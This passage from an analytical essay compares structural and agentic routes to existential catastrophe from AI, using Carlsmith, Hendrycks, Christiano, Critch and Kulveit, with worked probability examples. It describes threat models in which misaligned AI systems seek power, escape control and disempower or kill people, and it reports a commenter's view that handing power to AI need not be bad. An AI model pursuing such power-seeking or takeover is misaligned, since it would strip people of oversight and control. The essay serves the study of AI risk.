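Suppose, with invented numbers, that slow extinction takes 20 years and has a 50 per cent chance of happening if nothing else kills everyone first. If faster routes carry a 5 per cent risk each year, humanity has about a 36 per cent chance of surviving them for 20 years. The slow route then accounts for about 18 percentage points of the total risk instead of 50. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, it accounts for about 41 points. The objection therefore lowers the risk from slow extinction without lowering the total risk.

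The reduction could be larger than this calculation suggests. A world that avoided fatal attacks for 20 years, although many people could have carried them out, would probably have good defences and governments able to cooperate, so it should also be better at protecting its farmland and water. On the other hand, everyday activity is enough to cause pollution, while a powerful weapon does harm only if someone uses it, by choice or by mistake.

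### Disempowerment without death

Even if none of these routes killed everyone, people could permanently lose their influence. Under Ord's definition, which Kulveit and colleagues follow, this would be an existential catastrophe even if the family living on dividends never missed its influence.

A commenter on the forum version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* agreed that humanity would probably lose its influence but denied that this had to be bad. He thought people find the prospect disturbing because they feel loyal to the human species, and that someone with a more cosmopolitan morality need not object to a peaceful transfer of wealth and power to AI systems. This view is much easier to accept if those systems have lives that can go well, since people would otherwise be giving up the future to machines that feel nothing and cannot benefit from it.

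Accepting disempowerment is also different from accepting extinction. A person could welcome powerful AI successors and still insist that the people alive now should be free to live out their lives. Critch sees no need to sacrifice humanity to develop AI, and considers a willingness to do so disloyal.

For someone who cares only about how well people live, the harm from losing influence depends on how long people stay comfortable afterwards. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that whoever controls the food supply stops providing for people. The chance of this happening at least once is about 10 per cent over a century and about 63 per cent over a thousand years. People with influence face dangers too, and they have often mistreated each other. But they can replace a bad government or plant new fields, while people who had permanently lost their influence would have to hope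 that someone else did so.

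## Which premises replace goal misspecification

People could lose their influence because AI systems seize it, or because employers, governments and voters hand it over one decision at a time. The agentic argument explains the seizure by designers' failure to give AI systems the right goals. The structural argument needs other premises to reach a similar outcome, and its proponents don't all choose the same ones.

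### The agentic chain in six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives an unusually explicit version of the agentic argument. He divides it into six claims about the years up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. People will be able to build, at a price worth paying, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.
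2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, and together do something like a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
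6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Goal misspecification is part of the third premise. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned only if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price is incompetent, not misaligned. Misaligned behaviour can be fairly harmless to the world at large. An electricity controller that supplies only one of its two towns during certain storms has a faulty objective, but it isn't trying to gain or keep power.

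Competition is already one reason in this argument why people release dangerous systems. A developer who would have spent longer on safety may hurry to keep up with a rival, who then hurries too. Carlsmith adds that each release might carry only a small risk, but the risks add up across many developers. For instance, if each of 500 independent releases had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 39 per cent. He does not treat a race to the bottom on safety as inevitable, since drug companies also compete fiercely without an obvious one.

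In Carlsmith's argument, then, competition helps a power-seeking system get out. In the structural arguments, competition or selection does more of the damage itself.

| | What varies | What selects | What fails | Does a misaligned system appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Systems that training could produce | Training, then decisions to deploy | Control over objectives | Yes, from the third premise |
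| Hendrycks | AI agents and their instructions | Developers and customers under competition | Cooperation between AI and people | Yes, as the result |
| Christiano, Part I | Ways of reaching a target | Measured results | People's ability to correct the measures | Yes, though it needn't seek power |
| Critch | Firms, and how far they automate | Speed and output | Agreement between boards | Disputed |
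| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms, states and cultural practices | Competition between institutions | Institutions' need for people | Not necessarily |

The dispute over Critch's story is partly about a kind of case that Carlsmith also isn't sure how to classify, in which designers think a system is likely to seek power but deploy it anyway. He calls the power-seeking unintended, but admits that the choice isn't especially principled. Critch's boards are in a similar position when they cancel the check-ins after a warning that the software will drift from their wishes.

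### If every AI system did what its user wanted

If every AI system did exactly what its user wanted and answered truthfully when asked about its plans, Carlsmith's argument would fail at its third premise. Such systems could still be wrong about the world, because alignment concerns only what a system is trying to do. A dictator could also order an obedient system to seize power for him, but that would be misuse rather than misalignment.

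None of the six structural links mentions a disobedient system, so all of them could still hold if every system obeyed. The First World War may be a precedent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the view that European railways contributed to the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about this view, but it doesn't depend on the railways failing to work as intended.

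Hendrycks's conclusion does not follow under this test. Obedient systems could still vary, be copied and spread at different rates, and the ones that needed less supervision might well outcompete the rest, but they wouldn't be selfish in the narrow sense. Hendrycks's best reply is that the supposition wouldn't hold for long. If an alignment method failed for one system in a million, and the failures spread 5 per cent faster than the rest in each round of copying, they would make up half the population after about 283 rounds. A method a thousand times more reliable would only delay this until about round 425. But if people found and deleted 5 per cent of the failures in every round, the failures would never become common, so in this example continued detection matters more than a very low initial failure rate.

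This makes Hendrycks's argument an account of where misalignment comes from. It also covers the alignment of a system's descendants, which is Hendrycks's main worry and which Carlsmith deliberately leaves out. Carlsmith counts a system as fully aligned if no physically possible input would bring out misaligned behaviour, and he treats the alignment of any new systems it builds as a separate problem.

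Without goal misspecification, most of Part I of Christiano's story would disappear. A police chief who wanted less crime would get a system that tried to reduce crime, and it would tell her if complaints were falling but crime was not. The remaining problems would come from targets that people set for each other. A hospital director whose budget depends on the number of operations wants more operations, and a candidate who needs votes may want a misleading speech. For these cases, Christiano's story needs the premise that users gain by pursuing a bad measure and that the people harmed can't change what the users are rewarded for.

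*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the risks that AI poses to whole societies, describes a case of this kind. Employers use a program to predict who is likely to be arrested in the next year, and the police use it to decide whom to investigate. All of these users get the forecasts they asked for, but innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, so more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police then pay more attention to the unemployed, and the resulting arrests feed back into the predictions.

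However, the employers in this story keep their power, so it describes one group disempowering another. Harm to third parties threatens everyone only when it becomes a coordination failure, in which each person is harmed by other people's systems, as when each factory owner breathes the smoke from all the other factories.

Obedient AI could solve some coordination failures by sharing information. In Critch and Russell's example, a chatbot sends someone to Central Park for her lunch break. She has a relaxing walk if only one copy gives this advice, but a million copies giving it would create a terrible crowd. They suggest that a system should know roughly how many copies of it are running and adjust its advice. This works because nobody wants to be in the crowd. Sharing information doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm does better by dropping oversight even when it knows what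 the others are doing.

Critch's boards are in that harder position, and much of his story therefore still holds. In Critch and Russell's account, the Production Web becomes harmful only at the final step, when the automated companies have formed a closed loop and have no commercial reason to protect people.

That step no longer follows if the systems are obedient, because the owners' wishes would give each company a reason to protect at least its owners. In the story that reason is missing because the software learned its objectives by imitating business leaders, and those objectives turned out to be incompatible with human survival, which is again goal misspecification. To reach the same ending without it, Critch would need owners who don't mind the result, owners who have lost their property, or damage that no owner can prevent alone.

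The argument by Kulveit and colleagues holds up best without goal misspecification. It relies instead on the premise that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. An obedient AI system in a ministry serves the minister, and citizens have less influence over her once she no longer needs their work or taxes. Carlsmith comes close to this premise in his footnotes, where he counts companies and nations as human agents and notes that human abilities and values constrain them in ways that wouldn't apply to a company without people. He doesn't use this point in his six premises. If the premise about dependence is wrong, and institutions would keep serving people because of law, habit or affection, then obedient AI might help them do it better.

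Kulveit and colleagues also have to explain why people would let this happen, since ignorance is a poor explanation if every household has an honest adviser. People might still care more about next year's income than about their grandchildren's influence, or each might see that refusing alone would change nothing. The argument therefore needs short-sightedness or a failure to coordinate, in addition to institutional dependence. This outcome would also differ from the one that concerns Carlsmith, in which AI systems escape human control and disempower people.

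### If everyone could coordinate but AI stayed misaligned

If firms and governments could make and keep any agreement they all preferred, but nobody knew how to give AI systems the intended goals, they might agree to build no powerful systems until somebody learned how. Carlsmith's second premise would be weaker, because fear of a rival would no longer be a reason to hurry. But profit, prestige and the hope of curing diseases would still be reasons to build.

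The danger would therefore depend on whether people recognised it. A misaligned system that behaved well in every test could go undetected in a united world as easily as in a divided one. Coordination would give people more time for testing, which should help, but they might still test for the wrong things. Future generations also can't take part in the agreement, so people alive today might accept more risk than they should.

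Critch's story does much worse on this test. All the boards want their check-ins back, so they would restore them together, and regular correction could keep a roughly aligned system close to what they want. The two tests support Shah's view that the Production Web needs both misalignment and a failure to coordinate, at least to end in extinction.

In Hendrycks's argument, perfect coordination would remove the commercial pressure, so developers could breed docile systems without losing customers. But no agreement among people would bind systems that had already escaped and were copying themselves. In Christiano's story, police chiefs could all abandon a bad measure at once if they could still tell it was bad. The influence-seeking systems in Part II of the story would still be a threat, because they are dangerous for the same reason as Carlsmith's systems.

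How coordination affects gradual disempowerment depends on who takes part. Replacing workers and soldiers could suit all firms and governments, so they might coordinate perfectly on doing it. An agreement would protect ordinary people's influence only if they were parties to it and still had something the other parties wanted.

### How published classifications place the stories

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed someone. The crash shows why classifications of AI risk disagree. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

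Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the misuse, accident and structural perspectives by what someone who holds each would try to change. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse looks for a malicious person to stop or deter, and someone who thinks in terms of accidents looks for an engineer who could have been more careful. Someone who takes the structural perspective assumes that changing one person's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

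The Production Web is clearly structural by this standard, and so is much of Carlsmith's account of why people would deploy unsafe systems. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accepts the consequence and treats structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk. If that is right, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the danger from AI is structural, but we can still ask how much a given danger would shrink if the incentives changed.

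The same post classifies Part I of Christiano's story as neither misuse nor accident, on the grounds that competent people with good intentions could bring it about. But it begins by defining accident risks as those in which AI systems behave in unintended ways, and Christiano thinks the systems in his story do behave that way. The post has changed its test for an accident from whether the machine behaved as intended to whether a person was incompetent, and a story can easily count as an accident under one test but not the other.

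Confusion also arises over blame. One commenter on the post objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, because the engineers had chosen to put appearances first. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Shah said that "accident" suggested to him that someone was at fault, as Boeing was for the 737 Max crashes, while "structural" suggested that nobody in particular was. Another participant wanted a category between accident and misuse for negligent but unintended harm. The comments under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* include a finer scale borrowed from the law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee.

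Critch and Russell base their whole classification on accountability. They first ask whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, they class the harm as "diffusion of responsibility", which is where they put the Production Web. If there is such a group, they ask whether it expected a major impact, whether it expected serious risk, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state. The AI systems in the Production Web story do have the wrong goals, but the story's place in the classification depends on who would be responsible.

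*Threat Model Literature Review* addresses almost the opposite question, how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe. It sorts the possibilities by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. The cause may be specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in the objective it was given, or goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that fits its training but goes wrong in new situations. The path may be power-seeking by misaligned systems or the interaction of many systems. The review places Carlsmith's argument on the power-seeking path, with both technical causes. A story like Critch's could fit the interaction path, but it would also need a technical cause. An economy of obedient systems that gradually stops needing people has neither cause, so it doesn't fit the classification. This limit is reasonable for a review meant to help people choose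 alignment projects, but it isn't evidence that every catastrophe requires misalignment.

Comparisons of AI takeover stories have a similar limit when takeover means AI systems with undesirable goals making the most important decisions. The stories can differ in speed and in whether there is one dominant system or many, but they all involve misaligned systems.

More recent schemes classify gradual loss of influence more explicitly. Chin (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. He also cites one scheme that lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and another that separates AI races from rogue AI. These categories are convenient for dividing up work, but Hendrycks's argument would belong in two of them because it begins with a race and ends with rogue systems.

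Chin also notes that people often use "structural" for risks with non-linear causes, in which small failures interact or amplify themselves. For example, a minor fault could spread through a supply chain and shut it down even if no firm had a bad incentive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the word differently. Their sense covers two firms that drop oversight because each fears the other, even if every step is simple and predictable. The stock market crash of May 2010 arguably fits both senses. Critch and Russell cite it as a case in which trading algorithms from many companies together cut the value of American shares by more than a trillion dollars within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage.

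### Rivals, stages or two descriptions

In Critch's story, the agentic and structural chains seem to describe the same events. The companies had the wrong objectives, and competition stopped anyone from correcting them. Either better alignment or better coordination would probably prevent the catastrophe, so it makes little sense to single out one failure as the real cause.

Hendrycks's argument and Carlsmith's fit together as stages of one process, in which competition produces or releases misaligned systems that later seek power. Gradual disempowerment could also be an early stage of a takeover. If people had already handed power stations, courts and weapons to AI, a power-seeking system would have less left to seize, and Carlsmith's fifth premise would be more likely to hold. An early takeover attempt might also frighten people into taking back some of that control.

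Only Kulveit and colleagues describe a separate route, because in theirs people can be disempowered even if alignment succeeds. Carlsmith disagrees with Critch's view that researchers should concentrate on many people delegating to many AI systems, and says he would feel substantially better if they could align one system with its designers. That is a sensible reaction to the Production Web, where honest and obedient systems would remove the most lethal step, but it is less reassuring about the route Kulveit and colleagues describe, where institutions no longer need people.

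Success at alignment could even speed up the structural route. Carlsmith points out that people won't buy a house-cleaning robot that kills their cats, so commercial success depends partly on alignment. An insurer might keep its human claims staff for years because it doesn't trust claims software, then dismiss them once the software reliably does what it is told. According to Chin, leading developers typically test their models for hacking ability, sudden loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The insurer's software could pass all of these tests, and passing them would make it easier to sell.

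## How probable the structural and misalignment routes are held to be

If better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely but speeds up the replacement of people, its net effect on humanity depends on how probable each kind of catastrophe is. Many people have published a probability of disaster from AI, often called "p(doom)", but few have said how much of it they assign to misaligned systems and how much to competition or conflict among people.

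### Breakdowns by route

Carlsmith's estimate covers only the agentic chain. In 2021 he gave his six premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. Multiplied together, they give about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later he raised that to more than 10 per cent. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes that the estimate stops at 2070 and covers only one type of scenario, so someone could accept it and still think the total risk from AI is far higher.

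In 2023, Christiano estimated probabilities for a wider range of outcomes, including a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter ones that they build do | 7% |
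| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| People ruin the future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Slightly more than half of the total, 24 points, doesn't involve an AI takeover. But some of that comes from misuse rather than the structural route, such as terrorism or a dictator using obedient AI to make his rule permanent. The ten-year window also excludes any decline that takes a century. Christiano expects a takeover to kill most people only about half the time, so his 22 per cent for takeover is not an estimate of extinction.

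He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another. His job concerned only the 15 per cent estimate for takeover by systems that people build, and he advised against deferring even to that. One commenter gave takeover a similar probability, 24 per cent, but added only about 7 percentage points for other disasters, because he thought the world was hard to derail. He also set aside 33 per cent for outcomes that fitted none of his categories.

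Critch's figures in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* are much higher. In 2024 he put the chance of human extinction by about 2050 at 85 per cent. He attributed 35 points to people losing control of one of the first few AGI systems (AI with roughly human-level general abilities). Of those, 28 were for events before 2030 that would leave everyone dead before 2040. The other 50 points were for "industrial dehumanization", in which automated industries come to sustain an economy without people. He thought this would most likely become inevitable between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die between 2040 and 2050.

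Critch could add the two figures because he defined them not to overlap. If people lose control of an AI system and it then builds an economy that kills them, he counts this in the 35 points, because nobody could have prevented the deaths after the loss of control.

The 50 points cover more than the structural chain, since Critch thinks this route also depends on some people being content to see humanity replaced. The estimate is also far higher than his 2021 one, which put the chance of extinction this century through a race of this kind at 10 per cent or more. His post explains how industrial dehumanization might happen, but not how he arrived at 50 per cent.

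One reader agreed that the slow route might well be the larger danger, though he gave both routes lower probabilities. He thought overseeing the first very capable systems might be technically easy, and that frightened people would prevent AI from improving itself explosively. Another reader replied that the heads of the leading companies were trying to bring about that kind of improvement.

### What safety researchers answered in 2020

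For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and some independent researchers, to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. The researchers were then asked how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was responsible. Seventy-five replied to the survey, which was conducted in August 2020.

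| Scenario | What happens | Route |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Agentic |
| Part II of Christiano's story | Many AI systems accidentally trained to seek influence fail catastrophically | Agentic |
| Part I of Christiano's story | AI systems pursue easily measured goals and people permanently lose some influence | Disputed |
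| War | People fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without AI | Partly structural |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | Neither |
| Other | Anything else | Mixed |

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 per cent for "other". These medians add up to less than 100 per cent because each comes from a different ranking of the respondents. The means were higher, at 15 to 18 per cent for the named scenarios and 25 per cent for "other".

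The survey leaves the structural share very uncertain because its categories don't match the two chains. If only war counts as structural, the mean estimates put the share at 15 to 18 per cent. Adding Part I roughly doubles this, and adding every "other" scenario raises it to 55 to 61 per cent. Clarke and colleagues grouped Part I with the two agentic scenarios, and the median respondent gave the three together 50 per cent. They also ran the survey before Critch published the Production Web and more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, so neither was among the options.

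Respondents also disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, yet 64 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (a random answer) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

The questions were about how to divide a risk, not how large it is. A half share is 5 percentage points for someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and 40 points for someone who thinks the chance is 80 per cent. Survey estimates of the total risk differ considerably between groups. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 by Müller and Bostrom, in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the risk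 at about 20 per cent and technical researchers put it at about 7 per cent. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that the median machine learning researcher in its large survey gave extinction from human-level AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance. Multiplying that figure by the shares from Clarke and colleagues' survey would be a mistake, because the two surveys asked different people about different outcomes.

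### Figures that combine the routes

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment could happen but give no probability for it. In an August 2025 interview, Rob Wiblin asked one of the co-authors, David Duvenaud, how he would divide his probability of doom between sudden and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud answered with a single range, putting the chance that nearly everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent.

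*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a January 2026 essay by one of the paper's co-authors for Imagining the Digital Future, also gives a combined estimate. It describes complete disempowerment and extinction, whether through a rogue AI or more gradually, as possibly "more likely than not". Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports a similar view from the co-author David Krueger for the case where governments don't change course.

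Cowen reported on Marginal Revolution in April 2023 that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent. The post did not include Hendrycks's definition of doom, his timeframe, or how he would divide the figure between the structural and misalignment routes. Dividing it might not help much, because Hendrycks argues that competition produces the misaligned systems. Cowen asked how well tested a model should be before a prominent researcher announces such a number.

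Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) listed other estimates, including about 20 per cent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei and 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton. None of these separates the structural route from the misalignment route. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

| Who and when | Outcome | Window | Misaligned AI | Other routes |
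|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Nearly everyone permanently loses power | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% | Not covered |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 22% | 24% |
| Hendrycks, 2023 | "Doom" | None reported | Over 80% in total | No split reported |
| Critch, 2024 | Extinction | By about 2050 | 35% | 50% |
| Duvenaud, 2025 | Nearly everything he values is destroyed | By 2100 | 70–80% in total | No split given |

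### Why the figures differ

These people disagree partly about which outcomes count as bad. Duvenaud's estimate of 70 to 80 per cent includes futures in which competition replaces humanity with strange but flourishing beings. When Wiblin asked what his estimate would be if he considered such futures good, he said 5 to 10 per cent, mostly because a permanent ruler might impose the wrong values. Changing his values but not his forecast therefore lowers his estimate by at least 60 percentage points.

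The same thing happened in a forum discussion prompted by the interview. One participant put the chance of a misaligned takeover at about 40 per cent and thought disempowerment without one was too unlikely to change what he told people. Another put extinction at only 15 to 30 per cent, but expected permanent disempowerment in about 90 per cent of the futures where people survive, which is 63 to 77 per cent of all futures. He counted people as keeping power only if each of them ended up with the resources of at least a star. The first participant didn't count it as a takeover if AI systems gained most of the world's wealth by legal trade, even if nobody had wanted this. A future in which people live comfortably on a small share of an enormous economy could therefore be a success for the first participant and a catastrophe for the second.

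In a separate discussion of gradual disempowerment, one participant gave a probability of about 40 per cent to a combination of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, and perhaps 10 per cent to a takeover by scheming AI, after allowing for safeguards. His 40 per cent includes outcomes in which a few people keep all the power, so it's a poor estimate of how likely humanity as a whole is to lose power.

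Estimates also depend on what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. Christiano's 22 per cent for takeover assumes realistic efforts at prevention. Without any such effort, he thought the chance might be about 50 per cent, although he doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning. Critch presents his 85 per cent as a forecast he would like readers to change. Two people who agree about how hard AI is to control could still give very different estimates if only one of them expects governments to act.

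People may also publish lower numbers than they believe. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* worried that readers remember the lowest figure in a range. He cited a published 2017 estimate of 1 to 10 per cent over the next hundred years, but had concluded from private correspondence with researchers that more than 80 per cent of specialists put the risk above 10 per cent. Such correspondence is weak evidence of what a whole field believes, though it does suggest that published figures can be a biased sample.

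### When a takeover comes first

Someone who thinks the slow route is very dangerous could still give it a low probability if they expect an early takeover to cut it short. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues similarly suggest that some of these respondents may have found the scenario as believable as before but come to expect another disaster first.

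Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of takeover, and a 30 per cent chance of structural catastrophe if no takeover occurs. The structural route then adds 30 per cent of the remaining 80 per cent, or 24 per cent, for a total risk of 44 per cent. If researchers prevented every takeover, and structural catastrophe were as likely in the rescued futures as in the rest, the structural risk would rise to 30 per cent. The total would fall by 14 points instead of 20, because some of the rescued futures would later end in structural catastrophe.

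The same calculation works for Christiano's and Critch's figures, if we treat all their other routes as coming after takeover.

| | Takeover | Other routes | Other routes if takeover were impossible | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 20% | 24% | 30% | 44% to 30% |
| Christiano | 22% | 24% | 31% | 46% to 31% |
| Critch | 35% | 50% | 77% | 85% to 77% |

On Critch's figures, eliminating loss of control entirely would reduce the risk of extinction by 8 points, while eliminating industrial dehumanization would reduce it by 50. This helps explain why he works on health care, although he calls loss of control the more imminent danger. On Christiano's figures, preventing takeover would remove 15 points of risk and preventing everything else would remove 24. Which problem deserves more work also depends on how much of each risk a person could realistically remove.

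In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi also considers gradual disempowerment a major problem in worlds that would have survived the faster threats.

The slow route could also come first and cause the fast one. Duvenaud said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he considers this the most likely course. People would gradually lose their connection to the state, perhaps until much of the military was automated. A coup or some unfamiliar kind of cartel would then take what power they had left.

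Such a future is hard to assign to one route. Suppose 30 of every 100 possible futures end in a takeover, and in 20 of those it succeeds only because people had already handed over their armies. All 30 count as takeover if futures are classified by their last event, but if they are classified by the first necessary step, 10 count as takeover and 20 as gradual disempowerment. Critch attributes extinction to whatever happened at the point after which people could no longer prevent it. In Duvenaud's scenario, that could be either the coup or the decision to automate the army, depending on whether people could still have reversed that decision.

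### Causes that both routes share

A race between developers can make both routes more likely because it discourages safety testing and human oversight. Suppose there is an even chance of such a race, and that the two routes are independent within each row below. The structural column gives the chance of a structural catastrophe if no takeover comes first.

| | Takeover | Structural catastrophe | At least one |
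|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 35% | 50% | 67.5% |
| No race | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Average | 20% | 30% | 41% |

Adding the averages gives a total risk of 50 per cent, which is 9 points too high because it double-counts futures in which a takeover happens but a structural catastrophe would have happened without it. Treating the two averages as independent gives 44 per cent, which is still too high because the race makes both dangers more likely in the same futures. Critch avoids double-counting by making his 50 per cent additional to his 35 per cent, but anyone who combines one author's figure for takeover with another's for structural risk can easily make this mistake.

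Preventing the race would help more here than solving either problem alone, lowering the total from 41 to 14.5 per cent. Preventing only takeovers would lower it to 30 per cent, and preventing only structural catastrophe to 20. Clarke made a similar point when a reader used the survey to compare the value of work on alignment with that of work on cooperation. He objected that some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely, so fields of work don't correspond neatly to scenarios.

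In this example, the absence of a takeover would be evidence that there had been no race. Of the futures without a takeover, only about 41 per cent contain a race, so about 26 per cent end in structural catastrophe. But if a technical invention prevented takeovers while the race continued, the structural risk would be the full 30 per cent. Avoiding a takeover is therefore more reassuring about structural risk if it results from caution than if it results from a better alignment method.

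Some causes make one route more likely and the other less likely. A single developer with a large lead might have nobody to race against, which would weaken the structural chain, but fewer rivals would be able to stop a misaligned system in its possession. Suppose one developer dominates in half of all futures, with a 40 per cent risk of takeover and no structural risk, and many developers compete in the other half, with a 60 per cent structural risk and no risk of takeover. The average risks are again 20 per cent for takeover and 30 per cent for the structural route, but here the total is 50 per cent, because no future carries both risks. We therefore can't work out from the averages alone whether the total is 41 per cent or 50.

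### Whether fewer assumptions make the structural chain likelier

The structural route can seem more probable because it relies on familiar processes. Duvenaud describes people losing control through "normal business-as-usual dynamics", even without a sudden takeover. In contrast, a reviewer of Carlsmith's draft argued in 2021 that takeover scenarios depend on quite specific premises. He thought people would correct most misaligned systems as they appeared, unless many systems kept up the same deception for a long time or one suddenly became much more capable.

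Firms will almost certainly compete, but the chain requires much more than that, and a slow process gives people many chances to interrupt it. If they had a 20 per cent chance of reversing the decline in each decade, it would continue for five decades without a reversal only about 33 per cent of the time. The pressure to automate might return after a reversal, but people would then have to fail repeatedly to stop the decline for the chain to be completed. A takeover, by contrast, has to succeed only once, perhaps within weeks.

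Counting premises doesn't settle the matter either, because any argument can have more or fewer of them. Two links with probabilities of 80 and 95 per cent could become a single link of 76 per cent without changing the conclusion. What matters is the product. Here are three invented sets of values for the six links, each assuming that the earlier links hold:

| Link | Doubter | Undecided | Believer |
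|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace people in most roles | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| AI systems, firms and states vary and compete | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Those that spread rely less on people | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Human control costs performance | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| Competitors don't hold back together | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| The loss becomes irreversible | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| All six | 1% | 11% | 48% |

The three people nearly agree about competition, and most of the difference between the doubter and the believer comes from the last three links, for which we have the least direct evidence. Their results are probabilities of irreversible disempowerment. If the undecided person thought disempowerment had a 25 per cent chance of ending in everyone's death, their probability of extinction would be about 3 per cent. Carlsmith's product of 5 per cent lies between the undecided person's probabilities of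 extinction and disempowerment, so multiplying plausible-looking guesses doesn't show that the structural chain is clearly more likely than the agentic one.

The calculation also goes wrong if someone estimates the chance of each link without assuming that the earlier ones hold. Suppose each link has a 70 per cent chance when judged alone. If the links were independent, the chance that all six hold would be about 12 per cent. But the speed of AI progress could affect every link, because faster progress makes people easier to replace and gives them less time to check AI's work or negotiate an agreement. Suppose each link has a 95 per cent chance if progress is fast and 45 per cent if it is slow, and that the two are equally likely. The average for each link is still 70 per cent, but the chance that all six hold is now about 37 per cent.

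This happens because each link that holds is evidence that progress is fast. The first link has a 70 per cent chance of holding. If it holds, the chance for the second rises to 79 per cent, and the chances for the next four, each assuming that all the earlier links hold, are 86, 90, 93 and 94 per cent. Using 70 per cent for every link therefore understates the risk by a factor of three in this example. Estimates of the agentic chain are open to the same mistake.

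Dependence between links can also lower their combined probability. A visible loss of human control might frighten competitors into an agreement, so the fifth link could be less likely to hold when the fourth does. If each has a 70 per cent chance, both would hold 49 per cent of the time if they were independent, but as little as 40 per cent if one tended to fail when the other held. With the other four links independent at 70 per cent, that lower figure would reduce the combined probability of all six from about 12 to about 10 per cent.

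Long chains of conditions can also make a danger look too small by leaving out alternatives. If pollution, shortages and armed conflict each had an independent 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 49 per cent. Authors who list many ways for a catastrophe to happen tend to get higher numbers than authors who list many conditions for it, even if both have the same events in mind.

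The case that the structural route is more likely than the misalignment route is stronger for a permanent loss of influence than for extinction. Of the separate estimates here, only Critch's has the slow route as the more probable cause of extinction.
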